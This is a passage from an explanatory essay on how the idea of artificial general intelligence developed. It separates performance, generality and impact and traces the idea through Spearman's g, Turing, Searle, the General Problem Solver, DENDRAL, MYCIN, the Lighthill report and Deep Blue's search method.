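# How artificial general intelligence became a concept of its own: generality, task-specific skill and real-world impact

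## What "general" and "impact" mean when applied to machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that works across many tasks and goals, including ones its builders did not foresee. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is competent in only one task or domain, such as chess. The goal of building AGI is about as old as the electronic computer, but the first known use of the name is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* helped to establish the term.

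People still disagree about what would count as AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with the release of its model Astra. Musser responded that month in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up how well a system does a task, how many kinds of task it can do, and what it changes in the world.

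### Performance, generality and impact

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator's performance at arithmetic is superhuman, because it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person. Generality is the range of tasks, goals or situations a system can handle. A calculator has very little generality because it only does arithmetic. By contrast, Musser calls the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) barely articulate but general. Users could ask them about almost any subject and get some sort of answer, though often a poor one.

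Impact is what changes in the world because people use a system. Calculators do only arithmetic, but they have had a fair amount of impact in shops, banks and classrooms. A far more general system has no impact if it never leaves the laboratory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that generality alone is not enough to drive change across a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and set off complementary inventions.

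*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind DeepMind's two-dimensional scale of that name, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so how general a system is depends on the target. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day already were AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics and do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code, but not reliably correct code, should not yet count as able to code. The two sides roughly agreed on what the chatbots could do but disagreed about how well a system must perform a task for that task to count towards generality.

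There is no agreed way to count tasks. A language model trains on a single task, predicting text, which sounds as narrow as chess, but Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that this task is special because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Some researchers therefore prefer grades of generality to a yes or no. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a five-level scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

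Superintelligence means performance far above the human level. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" and that he and his colleagues always expected machines to pass it. But many people who now talk about AGI mean something superhuman, according to Agüera y Arcas, and others mean something conscious.

### Impact as a yardstick and impact as a condition

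Some definitions of machine intelligence use paid work to decide which tasks count. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) lists the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test" among definitions by economic value. A program passes the test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, whether or not it replaces any workers. Progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

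When impact is a condition, an AI system qualifies only if the change has actually happened. "Transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on society compares with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, is a term of this sort. Morris and colleagues distinguish the potential of a machine "capable of substituting for labor" from a given level of labour substitution, which exists only once firms have put the machine to work. If a system could do everything an accountant does, but the law required a human accountant and no firm bought it, the system would equal the accountant by the yardstick but fail the condition, because nothing would have changed yet.

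Morris and colleagues want definitions to rest on potential, because requiring deployment brings legal, social and ethical hurdles into a question about what a machine can do. Requiring economy-wide change still has an advantage, because such a change is hard to mistake, while a system that passes every job-like test may disappoint in a real office. But a fairly narrow invention could also change the whole economy, so this requirement is a poor guide to generality.

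Using paid work as the measure leaves things out. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, whose economic value is often hard to define. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that choosing this measure means assuming that other work is worth less, which they call a value judgement rather than a technical finding. Morris and colleagues also object that a definition by economic value implies deployment. That objection seems to hold for definitions based on value a system has already produced, but not for those based on its ability to do valuable work.

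### General intelligence in psychology

The phrase "general intelligence" had a technical meaning in psychology long before anyone applied it to computers. In *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared the rankings of pupils at a preparatory school in Classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and a test of telling musical pitches apart. For each pair of abilities he calculated a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for Classics and French. A pupil who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others, even when the two had no obvious connection.

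Spearman then corrected for measurement error, since noisy scores agree less than the abilities behind them. To compare the two musical abilities with four measures of intelligence, he took the average correlation between the groups (0.56) and divided it by the square root of the product of the correlations within each group (0.40 and 0.71). The result was 1.04. A second formula gave 0.96, and the mean was exactly 1.00, from which he concluded that whatever the musical abilities shared was the very thing that the intellectual ones shared. (He tried the method out on a man and a woman firing at the same numbered bands of a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, and the correction brought this up to 1.00.)

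Spearman proposed that all these abilities draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which psychologists now call *g*, and that each also draws on a factor specific to it. The square of an ability's correlation with *g* gives the share due to *g*, which was 99 per cent for Classics, 74 for mathematics and 49 for music. He declined to speculate about what the common function was, and he wrote that his law needed much more evidence.

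*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a century of work in which correlations between test scores recur across populations and sets of tests. A single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and it predicts educational attainment and job performance. Researchers disagree about what the factor is. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two possibilities. The factor could be a cause, like the temperature that makes many cheap thermometers rise together, or a summary, like an economic index, which combines many numbers that move together but does not cause any company's success.

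At least two rival explanations make *g* more like the index. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that any two tests call on some of the same basic mental processes, so their scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues favour mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow, as language and reasoning do. In their mathematical model, each ability climbs towards its own ceiling with some help from the rest. The ceilings are unrelated and the model has no single source of talent, yet the correlations still come out positive. When all the abilities help each other equally, the model predicts exactly the same pattern of scores as a single underlying factor does, so correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right.

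Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the overlap explanation, pointing out that some very narrow tests track *g* closely and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability. Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism, arguing that *g* is already stable at the age of three, before abilities have had much time to strengthen one another, though van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. Van der Maas and colleagues conclude that researchers have reached no consensus on where *g* comes from after a century of work, and that a single factor in the scores does not imply a single module in the brain.

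Other critics say intelligence tests are racially biased, unfair to disabled people, and circular in the way the psychologist Edwin Boring described in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who collect these criticisms, think definitions of AGI are open to similar ones, because "intelligence" always mixes a description of behaviour with a view about which behaviour is good.

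In machines, *g* and generality are different things. In psychology, as Krakauer stresses, general intelligence means correlation between abilities, not the number of them, and the AI debate has largely gone on without reference to that literature. A correlation is measured across a population. If a hundred calculators of varying quality took ten arithmetic tests, the better ones would score higher on every test and a strong common factor would appear, but none of them could do anything except arithmetic.

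Krakauer looked for a common factor among 19 language models across five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than in people. He cautions that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which raises the correlations. Among models from late 2024 onwards, tested on slightly fewer benchmarks, the share fell to 64 per cent, but that figure is based on only four models.

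### How general the founders' aim was

The founders of AI wanted breadth, and they mostly described it without reference to *g* or to economic effects. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the format because questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample exchange, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong. The error is deliberate, because the machine has to pass for a person and perfect arithmetic would give it away.

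Turing's game covered a broad range of abilities, but only intellectual ones. He kept the players out of sight so that nobody would penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, and he closed with the hope that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". The game did not test bodily skill or usefulness, and a machine could win without changing anything outside the room.

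Turing's paper also describes a kind of generality that is easy to confuse with the one he wanted. A digital computer is universal: given enough storage and time, it can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states, so nobody needs to build new hardware for each new computation. But somebody has to write a new program each time, so the computer's range of tasks comes from its programmers. To get around this, Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Morris and colleagues object that in practice the imitation game often shows how easy people are to fool. That is a fair criticism of how the game is scored, but it doesn't apply to the choice of an open-ended range of questions.

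In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, which led to the 1956 meeting usually considered the start of the field. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This conjecture is sweeping, but it concerns each feature separately. It does not imply that a single machine would have all of them, and the proposal does not include that claim.

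The plan of work was also piecemeal. The proposers wanted machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of these. Their seven topics ranged from neuron nets to the role of randomness in creativity, but none covered how to combine the results.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came closer to a claim about breadth in a speech they published in 1958, which Roitblat (2025) quotes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. They expected the range of problems that machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". But according to Roitblat, most of the field had turned to specific problems by the end of the 1960s.

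### Strong AI is a claim about minds

People often confuse the distinction between general and narrow AI with the one the philosopher John Searle drew between strong and weak AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI, in his sense, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them.

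Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a customer in a story stormed out over a burnt hamburger, the program could work out that he had not eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts, which he cannot read, and an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. With good enough rules, his written answers would look just like a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. He argued that since he would be doing everything the computer does, running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

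The best-known reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can say that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed inside him, but Searle thought that this assumed what was in dispute.

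Whether or not Searle is right, his Chinese room argument doesn't depend on how broad a program's abilities are. Schank's program was very narrow, but Searle wrote that the same reasoning would apply to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena. On his account, extending the rule book from restaurants to law, physics and small talk would not help the man in the room understand Chinese. The argument doesn't depend on performance either, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. A machine that did every office job in the world could be a mere tool in his sense, and if strong AI were true, a program that knew only about restaurants might understand its stories.

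Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to test for it. The terms are still confusing, partly because the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others later used "strong AI" for roughly what is now called AGI, and people often use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI.

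## The General Problem Solver: a program not tied to one task

In 1957, the year of Simon's speech, he and Newell began building a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They worked with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded largely by the United States Air Force. The three had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that only proved theorems in elementary logic. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile survey of the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), credits it with proving 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

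The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb (heuristics) to avoid trying every possible proof. It searched about fifty branches for one of its harder proofs. In *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell estimate that blind search would have meant checking a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Some of the heuristics were specific to logic, but others seemed likely to help with any problem. In the same review, Simon and Newell describe a research strategy, acknowledging that they have fifteen years' hindsight. One step is to study several tasks, "winnow out the 'general intelligence' components" and build a broader program from them.

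In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) gives two reasons for the name: the hope that GPS would handle a wide range of tasks, and the fact that much of its organisation did not depend on the task. GPS justified the name much better by its organisation than by the range of tasks it handled.

Its designers split the program into two parts. The core, about 4,700 words of computer memory, held the problem-solving method and dealt only with "objects" and "operators" that change one object into another. Everything about a particular subject sat in a separate part called a task environment. The same core was used for logic and for a river-crossing puzzle. The task environment for logic took about 2,100 words. Its objects were formulas and its operators were rules of inference, and in one run the program had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R".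 The task environment for the puzzle took about 900 words. An object was a record of who stood on which bank, and an operator was a boatload.

### Means-ends analysis

The method in the core is means-ends analysis. It compares what you have with what you want, finds a difference, and looks for an action that tends to remove differences of that kind. GPS ran it with three types of goal, each of which could create the others:

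1. To **transform** one object into another, the program matches the two. If they are the same, it has finished. If not, it selects the most important difference and sets a goal of reducing it.
2. To **reduce** a difference, it looks the difference up in a "table of connections", which lists the operators relevant to it, and sets a goal of applying one of them.
3. To **apply** an operator, it checks whether the operator fits the present object. If so, it makes the change and goes back to comparing the result with the final goal. If the operator does not fit, whatever stands in the way becomes a new difference to reduce first.

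When an attempt fails, the program backs up to the goal above and tries something else.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. Three disks, large, medium and small, sit in a pile on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the pile to peg C, one disk at a time, using a spare peg, B, and never putting a disk on a smaller one. The differences are the disks on the wrong peg, and a person ranks them with the largest first because it is the hardest to move.

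| Difference, hardest first | Operator to try | Condition for applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Large disk on the wrong peg | Move the large disk | Medium and small disks both on the third peg |
| Medium disk on the wrong peg | Move the medium disk | Small disk on the third peg |
| Small disk on the wrong peg | Move the small disk | None |

("Third peg" means the one that the disk is neither leaving nor going to.)

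At the start all three disks are in the wrong place, and the method takes the large one first. The table lists moving the large disk, here from A to C, as the way to fix this. That is impossible while the other two disks are on top of it, so getting them both to B becomes a subgoal. The medium disk is the harder of the two to move. It cannot go to B while the small disk is on it, so the small disk must first move to C, which leaves B free. Nothing blocks that move, so the method can make it immediately.

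The first move therefore takes the small disk to C. The medium disk can then go to B, and the small disk follows it there, which completes the subgoal. The fourth move takes the large disk to C. The method then compares the position with the final goal again. The medium disk is on the wrong peg with the small one on top of it, so the small disk goes to A, the medium disk to C and the small disk to C. That makes seven moves, the fewest possible.

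The solver found its first move, small disk to C, by working backwards from the large disk. But the result depends heavily on how a person ranked the differences. If you rank the disks smallest first and follow the same procedure by hand, the small disk goes to C at once, has to come off again to let the medium disk through, and keeps getting in the way after that. The puzzle then takes thirteen moves, and at one point the disks return to an earlier arrangement.

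### What people had to supply for each task

Adding a new task to GPS took a lot of work, according to Newell. GPS-2-2, the version he documented, had only two complete task environments, logic and the river puzzle, and he wrote that adding another "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works".

He described what GPS would need to handle trigonometric identities. He and his colleagues had simulated GPS on them by hand but had not run it. A programmer would have to write one routine to read the formulas in and another to print them, list the identities as operators, choose and rank the differences, and fill in the table of connections. Each identity had to be entered twice, once in each direction, because GPS did not treat rules as reversible. Ordinary simplification, such as turning x + x into 2x, did not fit the standard format for operators, and an earlier version had needed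 about 200 instructions for it. GPS could use the rule A(B + C) = AB + AC, but a sum with an indefinite number of terms would take "additional ingenuity" from the programmer.

GPS also did not quite separate its method from the subject of the problem. In the river puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Newell's group compared the program with people, who moved physical pieces and often forgot earlier positions. To imitate them, the group wrote a special top-level routine for GPS. Newell considered the routine reasonably general, but no one had tried it on any other task.

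George Ernst and Newell (1969) gave the program its widest test in *GPS*, a book based on a 1966 thesis, which took it through eleven tasks. Besides solving the Tower of Hanoi and the missionaries and cannibals, the program had to integrate a mathematical expression, prove a theorem in predicate logic, parse a sentence, continue a series of letters and measure out water with two jugs. The other four tasks were puzzles about a father and two sons crossing a river in a small boat, a monkey reaching some bananas by pushing a box under them, turning over three coins, and crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once.

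For each task, a person specified the starting point, the goal and the permitted operators, along with differences and a ranking of them to guide the search. The operators were filling, emptying and pouring for the water jugs; walking, pushing, climbing and grabbing for the monkey; and the rules of grammar for parsing. The eleven tasks have little in common on the surface, which is good evidence that the method was not specific to any one subject.

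The General Problem Solver failed on the Königsberg bridges puzzle, which asks for a walk that crosses every bridge in the city exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, by counting how many bridges meet at each piece of land. A program that searches for a route cannot show that there is none, because that is a different question from the one in its task description. Someone would have had to restate the problem as one about proofs.

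The other tasks were small, and programs written for a single subject usually did better on it. This trade-off between generality and power shaped much of the field's later work. Each task also had a definite start, a definite goal and a short list of legal moves, and nobody had to deal with an opponent or decide what the problem was. Many problems outside puzzle books lack this form, and much of what people know about running a shop, for example, is hard to write as rules for turning one expression into another. Ernst and Newell saw how much depended on the way a problem was described, and they wrote *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) on the subject.

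### The 1958 prediction

Simon delivered the speech on the range of the human mind at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and its content was the work of both men. The speech claimed that machines which think, learn and create already existed, but it said only that the forecast about their range would come true "in a visible future".

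That forecast is about breadth and has no date. In the same speech, Simon made four other predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found to have real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of statements about programs. A separate machine could achieve each of the first three, just as a separate machine could simulate each feature of intelligence in the Dartmouth conjecture.

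Dreyfus compared the predictions with the record in 1965, two years before they were due. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus accepted that GPS had solved the river puzzle and others of similar difficulty, but he thought progress had stopped there, and he quoted Newell's admission in 1962 that most of the problems of organising such programs were "unsolved to some extent". Dreyfus was right about the pace, but his evidence was weaker against the undated claim, since a slow start is compatible with eventual success. To conclude that the whole approach would stall, he needed a separate argument that digital computers cannot reproduce some human ways of handling information.

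### "General intelligent action"

By the 1970s, researchers were describing more precisely what a general machine would have to do. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a draft lecture by John McCarthy, contrasts programs for particular activities, such as chess, with a general artificial intelligence able to "tackle any problem doable by a human". Newell and Simon gave their own definition in their Turing Award lecture, published in March 1976.

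In that lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns (symbols), combines them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing and destroying those expressions. Some expressions stand for things in the world, and others for processes the machine can carry out. A computer running a suitable programming language is an example. The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

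They then defined general intelligent action as having "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". This means that in any real situation, the system can act in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". Because of those limits, a slow machine, or one that gives up on very complicated problems, could still qualify, since people give up on them too. The definition is mainly about generality, with the range of human action setting how general a system must be, and it allows performance to vary.

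The definition also leaves out economic and military impact, although usefulness was one reason the work was funded. The Air Force sponsored Newell's guide to GPS, and the guide's preface justifies the research partly as a basis for better "command and control systems". The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency helped pay for the later work. In the lecture, Newell and Simon agreed that people build computers to carry out economic tasks, but complained that society often mistakes this for the only reason to build them.

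Newell and Simon thought of the hypothesis as an empirical one that "could indeed be false". GPS could lend it some support, because it showed that manipulating symbols was enough for several kinds of problem. But GPS came nowhere near handling "any real situation". Newell and Simon themselves remarked that when tasks are limited in scope, the designers can foresee all the variations accurately, so the system hardly needs to adapt. All the tasks that people gave GPS were of this kind, which made the gap easy to overlook.

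### The objection that GPS did not learn

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel count GPS among the famous early attempts at AGI, but deny that its problems were general because "there is no learning involved". They think that breaking goals into subgoals is probably necessary for any mind that plans, but that GPS did this too rigidly. Their requirements for AGI include learning from the environment and from teachers, and getting better at new types of problem with experience.

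The objection applies better to the program than to the problems, since the Tower of Hanoi is the same puzzle whether or not the solver learns from it. A typical run of GPS-2-2 began with a copy of the system from magnetic tape, to which a programmer added any new or corrected routines. Improvements came from the programmer, and solving the Tower of Hanoi a hundred times would not have given GPS a better ranking of the disks.

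In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), Newell and Simon explored the idea that GPS might improve itself by treating its own improvement as another problem to solve by means-ends analysis. But people still had to supply the differences and the table for the program that Newell documented four years later. The psychologist John Anderson found a similar gap in Newell and Simon's theory of human problem solving. In *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), he accepted means-ends analysis as a general account of how people think, but argued that the theory needed an extra component to explain why they improve with practice.

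Whether a system must learn in order to be general depends on who is expected to handle unforeseen tasks. If a person will always be there to describe the task, a fixed method that accepts many descriptions is general in a useful sense, and GPS was a real advance over writing a new program for each job. But GPS was not general at all if the machine has to handle new tasks by itself, because it could not start on a problem until someone had worked out the objects, the legal moves and which differences mattered most. In the Tower of Hanoi, that is most of what a person has to discover to solve the puzzle.

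## DENDRAL and Deep Blue: expert performance on a single task

The General Problem Solver worked on many small puzzles but excelled at none of them. In 1965, while its designers were still extending it, a group at Stanford University began a program for a single task. Edward Feigenbaum, a former doctoral student of Simon's, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg chose a task that chemists do all the time, working out the structure of an unknown molecule. Their program, DENDRAL, reached expert level on a few families of molecules but could do nothing outside chemistry.

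*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) used DENDRAL to contrast generality with "expertness", meaning performance judged together with the resources used to reach an answer. By 1971 DENDRAL had solved hundreds of problems. It compared well with the best human chemists on some families of molecules, but on most of chemistry it performed "as a novice, or worse".

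### How DENDRAL found a structure

A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample, breaks up the molecules, and records how common the fragments of each weight are. The chemist has to work back from the fragments to the molecule. The formula alone isn't enough to identify the molecule, because it gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they are joined. C₈H₁₆O fits 698 structures without rings, and C₂₀H₄₃N fits more than 14 million.

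At first, DENDRAL had two main parts. The Structure Generator listed every stable structure that fitted the formula, without repeats. The Predictor predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the real one. Together they covered every ringless molecule, but the generator produced too many candidates and the Predictor was too slow to test them all.

The group first tried discarding bad candidates early. If a half-built structure contained a cluster weighing 59 units and the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program dropped it. This crude rule worked fairly well for amino acids and failed on harder molecules. Next, they had the program run the Predictor on every half-built structure. That was slow, and the Predictor's theory mostly covered the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outwards from the middle.

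The group succeeded by adding a third part, the Planner, which read the spectrum before the search began, using rules gathered from expert chemists. One rule was for ketones, which have a carbon-oxygen pair weighing 28 units with a group of atoms on each side, and which tend to break next to the pair. In 3-octanone the side groups weigh 29 and 71, so the whole molecule weighs 128. Breaking it on one side of the pair leaves a fragment of 57 (29 + 28), and breaking it on the other side leaves one of 99 (71 + 28). Both fragments include the pair, so their sum is 156, the weight of the molecule plus 28. The program therefore looked for two peaks with that sum, and then for high peaks 28 units below each of them.

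A match gives the centre of the molecule and the weight of the group on each side, so the generator only has to arrange the remaining atoms. For 3-octanone, it produced four candidates instead of 698, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first.

The group then wrote a more elaborate Planner for amines, which are built around a nitrogen atom. This Planner could also use data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, to count methyl groups, which have one carbon and three hydrogens.

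| Amine | Structures that fit the formula | Left after using the mass spectrum | Left after adding magnetic resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-octyl | 211 | 39 | 1 |
| 2-ethylhexyl | 211 | 39 | 9 |
| Tri-n-pentyl | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Where the last column shows a 1, the rules alone determined the answer, so no search was needed. These problems took about half a second each, while the average ketone had taken a few minutes.

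### Knowledge, generality and power

Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already attributed DENDRAL's success largely to the chemical knowledge that controlled its search. Feigenbaum's slogan for this was "knowledge is power". According to a catalogue note with his initials, the generalisation first appeared in print in the 1971 paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues. It later became known as the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs at an expert level mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less because of how cleverly it reasons.

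The principle implies a trade-off, which Feigenbaum compared in 1968 to a "law of nature". The more kinds of problem a method can handle, the less power it has on each. Newell's explanation was that a method can exploit every extra condition in a problem. The ketone rule can cut 698 candidates to a handful because it assumes that the molecule is a ketone, and a method that has to work on any spectrum cannot assume that. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that their specialised methods solved amine problems up to thirty thousand times faster than their most general ones. The figure covers one program and one family of molecules, so it doesn't carry over to other subjects, though specialised methods are probably faster there too.

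The trade-off applies to single methods, and one machine can hold many methods. Ernst and Newell had discussed what the field called the "big switch" hypothesis, that a general problem solver is a collection of specialists plus a switch that selects the right one. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought human experts gave it some support, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. DENDRAL had a small switch, with a position for each family of molecules and a default that fell back on the slow general search. They thought this default was perhaps the most important position.

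If people write all the specialists, a big switch gets stuck, as GPS does, whenever a new kind of problem comes up. Feigenbaum and colleagues began to automate the writing of specialists with a program that derived new planning rules from the theory of how molecules break up. It produced specialists for alcohols, ethers, amines and two families of sulphur compounds without anyone interviewing a chemist about each one. In a retrospective, *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe this as the project's route to generality, in which the knowledge stays specific but its acquisition is automated. But people had supplied the theory, and it covered only one class of molecules.

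### MYCIN against the specialists

The best-known test of the knowledge principle came from medicine. MYCIN, another Stanford program, used if-then rules taken from specialists to choose antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program, so Yu, Fagan and colleagues ran a blinded one, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

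A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The treatments the hospital had actually given made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

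The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, ranging from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student scored 30 per cent. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection. So did those of three faculty members and the hospital's doctors, but the doctors achieved this partly by prescribing several drugs at once.

MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that it was better. The result suggests that it was about as good as the specialists at this task. No one came near 100 per cent because the judges disagreed among themselves. In one case four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN down. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were very few, and that they had not tested whether doctors would accept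 the program or whether patients would benefit.

They attributed the result to MYCIN's detailed knowledge base and to the fact that a program never forgets a rare disease. That knowledge was no use for other medical problems, such as a broken leg. MYCIN also never went into routine use, so it had hardly any impact on medicine. It combined expert performance with almost no generality and almost no impact, which a single scale of "intelligence" cannot express.

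### Lighthill's case against general-purpose programs

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the whole field. He spent two months on it, and the council published the result as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973). He sorted AI research into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of robots and programs for games and puzzles. He approved of the first two and thought the bridge had failed.

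His main argument was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine facts or moves grows so quickly with the size of the problem that general methods soon fail. He found that programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the subject, and he gave DENDRAL as an excellent example. He argued that general-purpose programs had always disappointed on actual problems, and that the general-purpose machine researchers hoped for "seems as remote as ever". He also credited people for the success of programs. The chess programs of the day played like a good English club player, but he wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human", while the computer offered speed and reliability.

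Lighthill and the DENDRAL group agreed about the evidence, but Feigenbaum and his colleagues took it as a guide to building better programs, while Lighthill took it as a reason to doubt that AI was a single subject.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that the middle category had its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He argued that it did not matter that people supplied the rules of thumb, because the point of the research was to learn how to express and combine them. He added that individual rules might be narrow, but the methods for combining them were not tied to any task.

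McCarthy made a similar case in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for airliners, built with conventional engineering, whose certified failure rate was below one in ten million. McCarthy pointed out that it had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing without radio on a dirt strip with potholes and possibly cows would be a job for AI. Special-purpose machines do well where engineers control the surroundings, which is a good argument for wanting generality even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

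But McCarthy conceded that people had oversold general schemes, including GPS, though he thought one would probably prove adequate in the end. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports it without explaining the mechanism that made it possible.

Lighthill was right about the state of the art. He reported that people who had studied the work generally believed that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. His evidence, like Dreyfus's, gave less support for abandoning the search. Even so, the report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. When the council's successor returned to the subject in 1982, it supported "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the kind of program Lighthill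 had praised.

### Deep Blue

Chess seemed to offer a way around the problem of narrow success, because people saw it as a test of the whole intellect. In a 1958 paper about their chess program, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon forecast a computer champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In May 1997, in New York, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

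Deep Blue searched ahead from each move it could make, considering the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scored the final positions and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent would also play well. Alpha-beta pruning let it skip most of this search. Suppose one move guarantees a score of at least +1, and the first reply examined for a second move brings the score down to −2. The program can drop the second move without examining any other reply, because the opponent can hold the score to −2 or lower.

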